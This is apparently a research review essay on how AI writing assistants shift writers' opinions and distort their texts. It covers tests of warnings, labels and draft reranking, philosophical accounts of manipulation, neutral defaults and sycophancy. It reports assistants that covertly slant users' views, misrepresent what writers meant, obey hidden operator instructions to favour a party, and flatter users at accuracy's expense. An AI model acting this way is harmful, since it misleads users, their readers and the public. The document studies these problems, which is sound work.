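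The two results may not conflict. Suppose the 1,097 people in the writing experiment were split evenly among four groups (control, no warning, warning and debriefing), with about 274 in each, and that their earlier and later answers correlated at 0.7. By the formula used earlier for follow-up surveys, the experiment could then reliably detect a difference of about d = 0.17 between two groups. If the assistant shifted attitudes by d = 0.4, a warning that removed 28% of the shift would make a difference of only 0.11, which is too small to detect reliably. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a warning doesn't solve the problem, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

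Röttger and colleagues tested notices about how an assistant changes the writer's text by repeating their main experiment with 669 new writers. Most of these writers had to close a pop-up twice, once before editing the assistant's paragraph and once before choosing between that paragraph and their own. Some pop-ups described changes that writers tend to dislike, such as seeming more extreme, some described changes that writers welcome, such as seeming clearer, and some described both.

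None of the notices made a significant difference. Without one, writers edited 23.1% of the paragraphs and preferred the assistant's version 57.8% of the time. Each group produced about 500 paragraphs, so the experiment could easily have missed a rise of a few percentage points in editing, but the notices clearly didn't lead large numbers of writers to correct their drafts.

Röttger and colleagues conclude that ignorance of possible distortion is unlikely to explain why writers accept it. But these notices were general. A specific notice might work better, such as one saying that readers would probably place this paragraph at 82 out of 100 and the writer's own at 70, because the writer would know what to correct.

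### Labels for readers

A label tells readers that AI helped write a text. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as paying college athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some were told that a human policy expert had, and the rest saw no label. On average, the messages raised support by 9.7 points out of 100.

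The AI label made almost no difference. The estimated gap between labelled and unlabelled messages was 0.1 points, and the plausible range rules out a reduction of more than about 1.7 points, or 18% of the total effect. Nearly everyone who saw the AI label believed it. Older people responded less to a message with the AI label than to the same message with the human label, but the sample as a whole did not.

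Earlier experiments had given mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* describes one in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they thought AI had written them, and another in which people rated the AI source as less competent but were just as willing to use its advice. The results may differ partly because the researchers measured different things. People can call an argument weak because a machine wrote it and still end up agreeing with it, so Gallegos and colleagues compared support for the policy before and after reading.

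Gallegos and colleagues chose policies that few people have firm opinions about, to give a label the best chance of showing an effect. They also described the model as an expert, which may have reassured some readers. Their data are from July 2024, and they warn that reactions could change as people get used to AI.

The experiment is weaker evidence about text that a person wrote with an assistant. Such text would have to be labeled as AI-assisted, and readers could reasonably assume the opinion is the writer's own. The effect that a label would need to remove is also much smaller. In the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues, assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.4 points further than unassisted ones, while Gallegos and colleagues designed their experiment to detect differences of about 3 points. Even if a label removed the whole advantage of assisted text, an experiment of that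 size would probably not detect the change.

### Choosing a more faithful draft

If people can't correct a slanted draft, developers could try to make the draft less slanted. Röttger and colleagues tested two ways to reduce assistants' tendency to make people seem more extreme, with 769 new writers. The assistants worked from each writer's bullet points, the kind of input that had produced the most distortion of this type.

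The first method added 113 words to the assistant's instructions, explaining that AI makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that the assistant should not distort the writer's stance. The added extremity fell from 7.4 points to 6.2, a drop that could be due to chance.

In the second method, called reranking, the assistant wrote ten drafts and a program picked one. The program relied on two models trained on the readers' ratings from the main study. One predicted where readers would place a draft on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). The other used the bullet points to predict where readers would have placed the writer's own paragraph. If *s* is the prediction for a draft and *t* the prediction for the writer's own paragraph, the draft's excess extremity is

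δ = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The program set a draft's penalty at 0.688 times δ if the draft was too extreme, and at 0.448 times the absolute value of δ if it was too moderate. The second multiplier was lower because fewer writers had objected to seeming moderate. The program then chose the draft with the lowest penalty. Here is an invented example for a writer whose own paragraph would score 70.

| Draft | Predicted stance (*s*) | Excess extremity (δ) | Penalty |
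|---|---|---|---|
| A | 82 | +12 | 8.3 |
| B | 76 | +6 | 4.1 |
| C | 62 | −8 | 3.6 |

The program would pick C, even though B is closer to the writer's stance. The formula also fails to penalize a draft that scores 30, which would argue the opposite side just as strongly. That should rarely matter when the assistant works from the writer's own reasons, but it could when the assistant edits sarcastic posts.

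Reranking cut the added extremity by 54.6%, to 3.4 points, a good result given how rough the predictions were. They differed from readers' actual ratings by an average of about 6 points for drafts and 9 points for writers' own paragraphs, so the program must often have picked the wrong draft for a particular person.

Writers preferred the assistant's paragraph to their own in 48.8% of cases with reranking, compared with 58.9% without it. The chosen drafts had lost some of the changes that writers want. The gains in confidence and clarity each shrank by 27%, and the gain in apparent knowledge shrank by 17%.

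These changes came together because readers infer them from the same features of a text. Suppose one draft says that vaccination must be compulsory because it saves lives, and another says that it should probably be compulsory, although the side effects are a worry. The second seems less extreme, but it also seems less confident, and its main point is harder to pick out. Readers' ratings of extremity correlated with their ratings of confidence (0.60), clarity (0.52) and knowledge (0.28). Reranking tended to reduce a quality more when it was more strongly correlated with extremity.

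Even with a correlation of 0.52, plenty of paragraphs are both clear and moderate. The program chose drafts by stance alone, so it did not favor these. It could instead use the clarity ratings that Röttger and colleagues already have to discard the least clear drafts, then choose the most faithful of the rest. They think the trade-off may be hard to resolve completely, and that developers will have little incentive to offer less distorting assistants until someone resolves it.

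### Changing when and how help appears

Other designs keep the same model but change how writers receive its suggestions. An assistant that waited for a request would avoid the interruptions that Bhat and colleagues observed. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes such a tool, which offers one short sentence at a time, but evaluates it by whether writers feel that the text is theirs.

Writing first and getting help later also seems to preserve users' feeling of being in charge. In *PeerPen* (2026), people who used an assistant to write supportive replies in online mental health communities described the work as a collaboration when they had written a draft first. Two who started from the assistant's text felt they were just cleaning up after it. However, the interviews with users of a slanted assistant showed that feeling in charge is not a reliable sign of how much the assistant influenced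 them.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) found that participants' answers resembled the AI's suggestions most when the AI supplied a complete answer, and less when it supplied an outline. A second version of the tool showed writers, as they typed, how similar their text was to the suggestion. In a small follow-up, people thinking aloud used this display to decide when to paraphrase. This could worsen the effect on opinions, because writers can lower their similarity score by rewording a borrowed argument without changing its substance.

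No experiment on these designs appears to have measured whether they protect writers' opinions. The table gives the closest evidence for each.

| Design | Why it might help | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions only on request | Writers can finish their own thought first | Sense of ownership |
| Write first, get help later | Writers commit to a view before seeing the AI's | Interviews about ownership; less distortion when the assistant starts from a full paragraph |
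| An outline instead of a full answer | Writers have to work out the argument | Texts resemble the suggestion less |
| Two suggestions from opposite sides | Writers see what a one-sided assistant leaves out | Noting reasons for either option weakened defaults |
| A list of changes in meaning | Writers can spot a claim they didn't make | None found |

Opposed suggestions look the most promising for inline assistants, because they help counter the slant, which a warning leaves to the writer. They would also double the number of suggestions to read, and might push everybody towards essays that take no side. Testing them would not be especially hard, since an experiment would need about 390 people per group to detect whether they halved a shift of d = 0.4.

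A list of changes in meaning would suit rewrites better than tracked changes alone. When a student's essay on self-driving cars came back with its reasoning reversed, tracked changes would have marked the edited words, but the student could easily have missed the reversal among harmless edits. A second model could compare the claims in the two versions and show the student that the drawbacks no longer outweighed the benefits. The model might miss some reversals and report others that aren't there. Researchers could compare the two methods by planting reversed claims in edited drafts and counting how many of them writers catch with the list and with tracked changes alone.

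## When influence is manipulation

Nobody has yet found a warning or a design that reliably protects writers from a slanted assistant, so it matters whether the remaining influence wrongs them. Critics usually call it manipulation. Giving someone a good argument is normally fine and threatening them normally isn't, but philosophers disagree about what makes influence between those extremes manipulative. Latent persuasion is a hard case because it can happen without anyone intending it, even when every sentence the assistant suggests is true.

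Calling something manipulation doesn't settle whether it is wrong. In *Manipulation, Welfare, and Dignity* (2016), Cass Sunstein, a Harvard legal scholar who helped develop the idea of nudges, separates the question of what manipulation is from the question of whether it is wrong, and also asks when it might be justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) gives the example of an interrogator who manipulates a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. Few philosophers would object to that. An assistant may also treat its users badly without manipulating them.

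### Four definitions

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decisions. Influence is hidden when people are unaware of it, or when it undermines assumptions they can usually rely on. In one example, a person loves martinis but shouldn't drink. Some friends openly tempt the person with perfect martinis. Others, knowing that the drinker worries about gaining weight, post articles about the calories in alcohol where the drinker will probably see them. Susser and colleagues count only the second group as manipulators, even though the articles lead to a better decision, because the drinker doesn't know the articles are part of a plan.

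Manipulators usually exploit a weakness, such as a bias or a low mood, and they tend to be more effective when they know a particular person's weaknesses. Strictly speaking, though, manipulation only requires that the influence be hidden. A companion paper, *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, uses a narrower definition of online manipulation that includes targeting and exploiting weaknesses.

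Guilt trips are the obvious counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows one from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. A father who thinks New York is dangerous keeps telling his daughter that her parents will be sick with fear if she goes there, and she cancels her trip. She can see what he is doing. Susser and colleagues reply that people in her position still make their own decision. In their view, her father coerced her if she couldn't resist, and she acted on a bad reason if she could. That description is strained, because guilt trips are among the first things most people would call manipulative.

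Klenk also points out that if manipulation has to be hidden, influence stops counting as manipulation when the target happens to notice it, even though the manipulator has done nothing differently. Susser and colleagues partly avoid this problem by also judging "manipulative practices", meaning strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation.

In *Manipulative Actions*, Noggle (1996) defines manipulation by what the influencer is trying to do. On his account, we ideally believe what is true, attend to what is relevant, want what we think we have most reason to want, and feel emotions that suit the situation. Manipulating people means trying to make them fall short of these ideals, as the manipulator understands them. Shakespeare's Iago does this to Othello largely through hints. He makes a misplaced handkerchief look like evidence and lets Othello conclude that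 his wife is unfaithful. The theory also explains why the same method can be harmless when used with a different aim. Someone who describes starving children vividly, to make a listener feel as sad as the facts warrant, is trying to move the listener towards the ideal.

On Noggle's view, however, a racist who stirs up racial fear while believing that fear appropriate manipulates nobody. Noggle accepts this and says that we can still condemn the racist for his racism. Similarly, someone who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat is wrong but isn't lying. *The Mistake Account of Manipulation* (Noggle, 2026) discusses a newer theory, on which manipulation works by getting people to make mistakes. This theory also covers nagging and peer pressure, which the earlier one handled poorly.

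Sunstein considers an influence manipulative if it doesn't do enough to engage people's ability to reflect and deliberate. In *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), he says such influence disrespects people's autonomy and may serve the manipulator's welfare instead of theirs. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he cites the rise of AI, algorithms and social media as a reason to reconsider the definition. His test doesn't require deciding how much of an influence has to be visible. Susser and colleagues report his example of graphic warnings on cigarette packets, which it would be odd to call manipulative just because the government hadn't explained the psychology that makes them work.

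But hardly anyone calls it manipulation to dress up for a job interview, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, even though it makes an impression without giving the interviewer much reason to believe it. Sunstein could reply that interviewers don't need protection from smart clothes. In that case, whether an influence is manipulative depends mostly on what counts as "sufficiently" in his definition. Susser and colleagues raise the same objection using the example of tricking a kidnapper to save his victim. If the trick is justifiable, it presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as it needed to, so it would not be manipulation, though Sunstein himself calls it that.

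On Klenk's definition, you manipulate people if you try to get them to do, think or feel something and don't care whether your method shows them any reasons they have for it. This covers guilt trips, as well as Klenk's example of Marianne, a moderate Republican who knows that radicals on Twitter are trying to make her angry and gets angry anyway. In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) replaces the word "careless" with "indifferent", because many manipulators choose their methods with great care.

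Klenk's definition is so broad that parents who get a toddler to bed by whatever works are manipulating the child. He accepts this because he doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself. But it means we could show that an assistant manipulates people and still not know whether anyone should object.

### The definitions applied to an assistant

Suppose somebody is writing to a local newspaper about an election. Their assistant suggests more arguments for one party than for the other, and every argument is true and relevant. There are four versions of the story:

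- **Secret instruction:** An operator who wants the party to win has told the assistant to favour it, and hides this from users.
- **Unknown slant:** The slant comes from the training data, and nobody knows about it.
- **Measured slant:** The company has measured the slant and doesn't care who wins. It releases the assistant anyway because fixing it would delay the launch.
- **Disclosed slant:** The operator slants the assistant on purpose but tells users plainly which party it favours, and the writer carries on.

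The table shows whether each version is manipulation under each definition. The answers come from applying the definitions, since none of the four philosophical works discusses these cases.

| Definition | Secret instruction | Unknown slant | Measured slant | Disclosed slant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues: hidden influence | Yes | No | Only if the company means to keep the slant hidden | No, if the writer understands the influence |
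| Noggle (1996): trying to lead someone astray | Yes, in most cases | No | No | Only if the operator thinks the missing arguments matter |
| Sunstein: too little engagement of reflection | To some extent | To the same extent | To the same extent | Less, if the notice makes the writer reflect |
| Klenk: indifference to revealing reasons | Yes, if the operator cares only about what works | No | No, unless the slant serves some aim for users | Yes, if the operator cares only about what works |

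The answers differ because each account depends on a different fact. Susser and colleagues look at what the writer can know, Noggle at what the operator believes, Sunstein at how the writer thinks, and Klenk at how the operator chose the method.

For Noggle, whether the secret instruction is manipulative depends on the operator's sincerity. A cynical operator who knows that the other party has good arguments and leaves them out is trying to make writers overlook something relevant. A true believer may think that the other party has no good arguments, and so isn't trying to mislead anyone about the election. But a true believer who wants writers to assume that the assistant is neutral is trying to make them believe something false. Disclosing the slant would remove that deception, but it would not excuse the cynic, because Noggle thinks that people can be manipulated while fully aware of what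 is happening to them.

Sunstein's definition gives the same result for the first three versions, because the writer sees identical suggestions in each and the definition, as worded, doesn't mention anybody's intentions. It is therefore the only one of the four definitions under which the accidental slant could be manipulation. Whether it is depends on how much reflection a political letter requires. The assistant gives the writer something to think about, though only from one side. Susser and colleagues argue that people should be freer from interference in political decisions than in shopping, which would be a reason to require a lot of reflection.

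In the 2026 experiment, writers whom researchers had warned about the assistant's slant shifted their attitudes about as much as the others. This is a problem for Susser and colleagues, who hold that people who know about an influence can weigh it like any other consideration. They could answer that the warning revealed the slant but not what the assistant had left out of any particular suggestion, so that part of the influence stayed hidden. This is a fair reply, but it implies that no general notice would be enough. They could also say that the warned writers chose freely, like the drinker who accepts the martini, but that would be more convincing if most writers had noticed their opinions changing.

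### Manipulation without intent

Noggle gives two reasons for thinking that manipulation requires intent. First, manipulation resembles lying, and people who say what they believe aren't lying even when they are wrong. Second, forbidding manipulation would make little sense if people couldn't tell whether they were doing it. Susser and colleagues add that everyone expects to be unaware of some causes of their behaviour, so people are unlikely to feel like puppets when an influence is accidental, but they do when they discover that somebody was meddling on purpose.

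Other philosophers think this condition is too strict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Marcia Baron holds that it is enough to want someone to do something and be reckless about how one gets them to do it, even if one is unaware of having this aim. Kate Manne gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents seem manipulative even though Joan doesn't consciously mean to make her relatives feel guilty.

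These examples show that the intention behind manipulation need not be conscious. But Joan clearly wants attention, so the examples don't show that manipulation can happen when nobody wants anything. A slant that nobody wanted is therefore harder to classify as manipulation.

Software can also influence people in ways nobody intended. Suppose a company's program tests different kinds of suggestions and keeps those that users accept most often. It might end up offering one-sided arguments because they are easier to agree with than balanced ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar program and several ways to describe it. We could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and deny that the program manipulates anyone. We could also say that the program manipulates in a looser sense, or blame its designers for taking too little care.

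Klenk's 2024 version replaces intention with function. A website that makes subscriptions hard to cancel has the function of locking customers in, whatever its designers intended. Similarly, a program that keeps the suggestions users accept most often has the function of getting users to accept its suggestions.

This helps distinguish two kinds of unintended slant. In the program that keeps whatever users accept, the slant exists because of its effect on them, whereas a slant inherited from web pages would exist even if it influenced nobody. It seems reasonable to call the first kind manipulation, at least loosely, because the system selected an influence because it worked. The second is more like a library that has few books on one side of a question because publishers happened to print few.

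Judging generative AI systems by their function risks classing too many of them as manipulative, as Klenk acknowledges. An assistant tuned to get its suggestions accepted would count as manipulative even if those suggestions were perfectly balanced, because nobody tuned it to show users their reasons. One way to limit this risk would be to ask whether the selected suggestions leave users with a worse grasp of the arguments than they would otherwise have had.

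A company that has measured its assistant's slant can't claim ignorance, but it doesn't want its users to vote for anyone, so it lacks even the aim that Baron requires. Negligence is a better description than manipulation. A manufacturer who knowingly sells bathroom scales that read two kilos light has wronged his customers, whether or not he wanted them to eat more. If the company later discovers that the slant attracts users and keeps it for that reason, the charge of manipulation becomes much stronger.

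Noggle thought manipulation was poorly suited to blame and punishment, because outsiders can seldom know what a manipulator believes. To decide whether Smith is manipulating Jones by making him angry, we would have to know how angry Smith thinks Jones is, how angry Smith thinks Jones ought to be, and what effect Smith expects to have. Companies leave more evidence because they write down hidden instructions, test results and often their reasons for releasing a product, although outsiders rarely see these records.

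### When the suggestion is a good argument

The writer who typed "In my view," and paused got a suggestion that the death penalty violates the Eighth Amendment. If they thought about the argument and found it convincing, it is hard to claim the suggestion bypassed their reason.

The philosopher Neil Levy argues in *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink* that even ordinary nudges needn't bypass reasoning. Supporters and critics of nudges tend to agree that they act on automatic, unintelligent parts of the mind. Levy thinks this underrates those parts. He calls something a reasoning mechanism if its function is to respond appropriately to reasons, which means changing a belief or an inclination by as much as the reason warrants. A mechanism can do that quickly and without our noticing. For example, candidates at the top of a ballot paper get a small advantage. Levy grants that their position is not a good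 reason to vote for them, but argues that the mechanism behind the effect may still be an intelligent one, which usually responds to good reasons and is sometimes given a bad one.

His view fits the finding that people often read a default as an implied recommendation, since a recommendation from someone who knows the subject is a reason to accept the default.

In *Nudges in a post-truth world*, Levy defends a narrower class of nudges, which he calls nudges to reason. These change people's minds by making them more responsive to genuine evidence, for instance by arranging for them to hear it from a source that won't put them off. Geoff Keeling objected that Levy had not shown that such nudges respect autonomy. In *Nudges to reason* (2017), Levy replied that Keeling had shown at most that they may threaten autonomy when used in certain ways and circumstances.

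A writing assistant has to be judged by the circumstances in which it is used. In *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence*, Parmer analyses nudging as triggering a person's disposition to decide by a particular mental shortcut, and uses this analysis to clarify the worry that nudging undermines people's ability to reason well. A shortcut that works when suggestions come from a fair source may fail when the source is slanted.

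Inline suggestions look like an easy case for Levy because they can state a reason outright. The trouble comes from the selection, as in the earlier example of an assistant that suggests four of the five arguments on one side and only one of the five on the other. Suppose the arguments are equally good and independent, and each should double a reader's odds that its side is right. Someone who starts undecided and reads all ten should remain undecided, but someone who reads only the suggested five should favour the first side by odds of

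2⁴ / 2¹ = 8 to 1

which is a probability of about 89%. This reader has given every argument exactly the weight it deserves. The mistake is to treat the suggestions as a fair sample of the arguments, which is understandable when the assistant seems only to be helping the writer finish a sentence.

By Levy's own standard, each suggestion can appeal to a writer's reason while the whole series leaves the writer's opinion less responsive to the evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises a similar worry about nudges that only provide information, since somebody has to choose the information. It also describes Massimo Renzo's view that manipulators exploit people's ability to respond to reasons rather than bypass it. A slanted assistant that supplies only good arguments would exploit that ability if somebody had slanted it for that purpose.

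People also leave things out when they argue. We don't usually accuse a friend of manipulation for arguing for one party, because we know whose side the friend is on and can ask somebody else. An operator who hides a writing assistant's slant takes away the writer's reason to look for the other side.

Under Klenk's definition, good arguments can be manipulative even when they aren't slanted. He discusses Moti Gorin's example of a politician who gives voters rational arguments only because she expects this to win her the election. Klenk thinks she may be manipulating them, since she would use something else if it worked better. This seems to stretch the word "manipulation" too far. If the arguments are sound and voters also hear her opponents' arguments, her motives give them a reason to distrust her in future, but it's hard to see how she has made their decision worse.

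Whether writers are responding to reasons is partly an empirical question. In the experiment on standardised testing, the arguments had less effect when presented as a list than as writing suggestions, but that may only be because writing made people consider them more carefully. Researchers could find out more by giving some writers strong arguments and others weak ones. If the weak arguments changed attitudes just as much, the writers would not be responding to reasons in Levy's sense. A larger shift from the strong arguments would suggest that at least some of the influence goes through the writers' own judgement.

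### Wrongs that don't depend on manipulation

Some philosophers doubt that so much should depend on whether an influence counts as manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes Sophie Gibert's argument that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. Barnhill similarly suggests identifying the feature of an influence that prompted the complaint, then asking whether influence with that feature is a problem. Two features of writing assistants should be examined this way, because either can be objectionable even without manipulation.

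An assistant can misrepresent writers without changing their minds. If it softens a tenant's angry letter, the tenant may be as angry as before, but the landlord now thinks the matter is less urgent. Röttger and colleagues found that assistants made readers' impressions of writers less accurate overall. Misrepresentation can happen even when the assistant favors no side, for example if it makes everybody sound more certain, and even when the writer has had plenty of chance to reflect. We detect it by comparing the text with what the writer thinks, whereas manipulation concerns how the writer came to think it.

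Responsibility for misrepresentation can shift to the writer. A writer who knowingly sends a draft that overstates their confidence, because it sounds better, is misleading the reader with the assistant's help. But a writer who asked only for corrections and got back a reversed argument has a complaint against the company. The reader may have a complaint in both cases.

The other feature is one company's influence over many people. Even if every user of an assistant knew about its slant, understood it and was happy to keep using it, they could consent only to its influence on their own letters, not on behalf of the people who read those letters or share a government with them. The company would have a say in public debate that nobody gave it and that its competitors or voters might be unable to take away. It would have this power even if its assistant were currently balanced, because it could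 change the assistant's instructions at any time.

When an assistant pushes all its users weakly in the same direction, the effect adds up across an electorate, whereas strong pushes in many different directions can cancel out. A definition of manipulation is a poor guide to this danger. Susser and colleagues focus on individuals rather than institutions, and they worry more about manipulation the more closely it targets a particular person. By that measure, an assistant that leans the same way for everybody is a mild case.

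## Which defaults can be justified

A company accused of steering its users could answer that every assistant steers people somehow, since it has to suggest one sentence or another. Thaler and Sunstein (2003) made this argument in general form in *Libertarian Paternalism*. In their example, the director of a company cafeteria discovers that the order in which she sets out the food affects what people choose. She can arrange it to make customers better off, at random, or to make them as fat as possible. She has to choose some order, and Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would recommend the random or the malicious one.

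They make the same point about pensions. An employer that enrolls only those who sign up is still choosing a default, even if it seems to be leaving people alone. No law of nature requires that employees who stay silent save nothing. Making everybody choose is also a rule the employer has picked, and many employees would rather not have to decide.

### Whether an assistant has to suggest anything

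*From Libertarian Paternalism to Nudging* (Barton and Grüne-Yanoff, 2015) raises three objections. First, designers can sometimes present a choice neutrally. Second, although every setting has some influence, designers can still refrain from influencing people on purpose. Third, even where no neutral arrangement exists, designers need a separate justification for pushing people towards what is good for them.

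The philosophers Hausman and Welch (2010), quoted in Collins's *Do nudges diminish autonomy?* (2018), accept that shaping people's choices must be permissible when nobody can avoid it. But they think someone who does it deliberately still imposes their will on others, even if the same human weaknesses would have distorted the choice anyway.

The argument that designers can't avoid steering people's choices mostly fails for inline suggestions. Unlike a cafeteria, which has to put its food somewhere, an assistant doesn't have to complete "In my view,". It could make no suggestions on contested questions or wait until the writer asks for help.

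Silence has problems too, because somebody has to decide which questions are contested and build a filter that detects them. *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, a position paper by Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), warns that a model becomes biased if it refuses political requests from one side more often than the other. If the filter blocks help on 60 of 100 drafts for a policy and 90 of 100 drafts against it, the assistant will help with 40 drafts for the policy and 10 against. Supporters then get four times as much help, even though no single suggestion is slanted. This could happen by accident if opponents used more of the words that trigger the filter.

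The unavoidability argument works better for rewrites. When somebody asks an assistant to tidy up a political post, the result has to express some opinion with some degree of force. But unlike the cafeteria director, the assistant has a record of what the person wanted before it intervened.

A company's knowledge of its assistant also matters. In *The inevitability argument for choice architecture and the evidence-based view*, Ivanković and Moles (2025) imagine that the director, an expert on behaviour, loses her job after customers protest. Staff who don't understand the layout's effects then happen to recreate nearly the same one. Her successor, also an expert, sees what effect it will have and happily leaves it alone. Ivanković and Moles think customers have as much reason to complain about him as about her, since both knew what the layout would do and could have changed it. By the same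 reasoning, a company that has measured its assistant's slant can't defend itself by saying that it never changed the model's opinions.

Ivanković and Moles's argument requires reliable predictions. A company can measure fairly well how its assistant changes texts, but it can't yet predict how much its users' beliefs will shift, so its responsibility for the changes to texts is clearer than its responsibility for the shifts in belief. Ivanković and Moles also stress that their argument doesn't settle which arrangement a designer should choose.

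Thaler and Sunstein's answer is to choose the default that makes people better off. That works reasonably well for pensions, because most people want some money when they retire. It gives little guidance on political opinions, because favouring or opposing a higher minimum wage doesn't make a writer better off in the way that savings do. A company therefore can't defend a political slant as good for the user. It would have to argue that its side is right, or try to be neutral.

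### Five meanings of "neutral"

Fisher and colleagues argue that complete neutrality is impossible. There is no neutral point between left and right, because moderate views are also a political position, and saying nothing tends to favour whichever side is already stronger. Even the ideal of neutrality rests on particular values, such as tolerance. A model also picks its words partly at random, so it could be balanced on average and still be biased in a particular answer. But Fisher and colleagues borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's point that neutrality can be a matter of degree, and describe eight ways to approximate it, from refusing to answer to having a market of many differently biased systems.

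An example shows how far apart such approximations can be. A café worker drafts this post and asks an assistant to improve it: "Raise the minimum wage to $20. I work full time and still can't pay my rent. It won't cost a single job." Suppose that 62% of the public want a higher minimum wage, and that the best research finds that a rise to $20 would increase most low-paid workers' earnings but cost some jobs. (These are invented facts, to keep the example simple.)

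| Meaning of "neutral" | What happens to the post | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Equal space for each side | It gains a case against the rise, as long as the case for it | It no longer expresses the worker's view |
| Same treatment of mirrored requests | It becomes as forceful as an opponent's post would | Both posts may be wrong or exaggerated |
| Matching public opinion | It moves towards the average view | Unpopular views become harder to express |
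| Matching the evidence | It now says that the rise would cost some jobs | The worker didn't say that |
| Fidelity to the writer | It reads better and makes the same three points | The false claim about jobs stays in |

Giving each view equal space suits someone who asks what the arguments are. Fisher and colleagues call this "reasonable pluralism" and note that someone has to decide which views are reasonable. For a post about the minimum wage, that includes deciding whether to mention abolishing it. Giving weak and strong arguments the same space can also mislead people about how strong they are. When Fisher and colleagues tested models from the time, GPT-4o presented several viewpoints in response to 99.3% of questions about political opinions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same for 68.8% of questions about universal human rights, where the researchers thought a direct answer was appropriate.

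Treating mirrored requests alike resembles what Fisher and colleagues call "uniform neutrality", which requires consistent answers whoever is asking and whichever side a topic favours. An auditor could test for it by writing an opposite version of the worker's post and comparing the two edits. On the stance scale used earlier, an assistant would pass if it moved a post in favour from 0.7 to 0.8 and a post against from 0.3 to 0.2, even though both writers would seem more extreme. It would also pass if it left false claims in both posts. The opposite of a post isn't always obvious, since an opponent of a $20 minimum wage might want $15 or no minimum at all. The test's great advantage is that an auditor can run it without deciding who is right about wages.

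Matching public opinion seems the weakest of the five. The 62% who want a higher minimum wage may not want $20, and the figure could be quite different in the worker's own city. In Tsirtsis and colleagues' model of how opinions spread, such an assistant would set *v*, the position it leaves unchanged, to the population's average. This would keep the average the same but move every post towards it. With an average of 0.62 and *m* = 0.8, a post at 0.9 becomes 0.84 and a post at 0.2 becomes 0.28, so the gap between them shrinks by a fifth. Thaler and Sunstein discuss a similar rule, setting whatever default the majority would choose, and warn that it could be circular because the majority's choice may itself depend on the default. Similarly, if assistants have already influenced public opinion, an assistant that matches it would partly be reproducing that influence.

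An assistant can use the evidence to correct the worker's claim about jobs, but the evidence can't settle how many lost jobs would be acceptable in exchange for higher pay. Matching the evidence can also conflict with treating both sides alike. If an opponent's post says that half of all cafés will close, and that is less accurate than the worker's claim, the assistant will correct the opponent more heavily. Anyone who counted corrections would call that bias. It seems fairer to hold both posts to the same standard of accuracy than to give them the same number of corrections.

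Fidelity is the only one of the five that directly prevents an assistant from misrepresenting the writer. Fisher and colleagues' "reflective neutrality" is broader, with the whole system mirroring the user's political bias. They warn that it may reinforce people's biases and reduce their exposure to opposing views. By contrast, an assistant can be faithful to a draft without knowing anything else about its author.

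Much of the conflict arises because all five rules are applied to the wording of one post. An assistant could keep "It won't cost a single job" in the text and add a comment beside it saying that research has found some job losses. The worker would then know about the problem and could decide what to do, and the post would still be the worker's own. The assistant would follow the fidelity rule in the text and the evidence rule in its comments. Mirrored requests are a way to audit both the text and the comments, since an assistant that queried only one side's claims would be slanted even if every comment was correct. The equal-space rule would apply when people ask for the arguments.

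The assistant can't use fidelity as a guide when the writer hasn't taken a side yet. If the text so far is "In my view, the minimum wage", there is no opinion to be faithful to, so the assistant has a good reason to wait.

### What fidelity costs

An assistant that reflects its users' opinions may end up flattering them. Researchers call this sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and avoid challenging them even when criticism would be more useful. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied sycophancy by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini different instructions. They tested an "objective" version that put accuracy before agreement, a strongly sycophantic version that put agreement before accuracy, a mildly sycophantic version, and an ordinary version with no special instruction.

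In one experiment, 200 people discussed three policies, such as making a four-day working week standard, with one of these versions. In another, 198 people drafted two emails, one complaining to a shop and one to a property manager, and revised them after feedback. The first two rows of the table come from automated tests and the rest from the experiments.

| | Objective | Ordinary | Strongly sycophantic |
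|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the user's stated view (one set of questions) | 54.8% | 71.7% | 89.5% |
| Correct answers after repeated challenges | 81.9% | 59.6% | 8.7% |
| Discussions that made people less confident | 13.9% | 3.6% | 9.7% |
| Discussions that strengthened people's opinions | 19.0% | 28.3% | 26.4% |
| Average words added to the email | 14.7 | 8.9 | 8.8 |
| Average gain in email quality (0–5 scale) | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.24 |

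On a five-point scale, people who discussed policies with the objective version rated it about 0.8 points lower for respect and about 0.6 points lower for satisfaction than the ordinary version. The strongly sycophantic version was rated no better than the ordinary one, perhaps because the ordinary one was already agreeable. A separate test looked at feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. Among comparisons that showed a difference, the ordinary model was more positive when users said they really liked the piece in 94.7% of cases, and the objective version in 65.2%. A café worker who says how pleased they are with their post may therefore hear nothing about the jobs claim.

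The differences in email quality were small enough to be chance, which is mildly encouraging because franker feedback didn't make the emails worse. But the experiment provides little evidence on whether sycophancy entrenches errors, because a complaint about the wrong headphones contains few claims to get wrong. Naveed and Fain cite work by Rathje and colleagues that is more relevant to politics. It found that conversations with a sycophantic AI made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Naveed and Fain also acknowledge that their instructions changed the assistant's tone as well as its tendency to agree, so participants may have disliked the objective version's tone rather than its independence.

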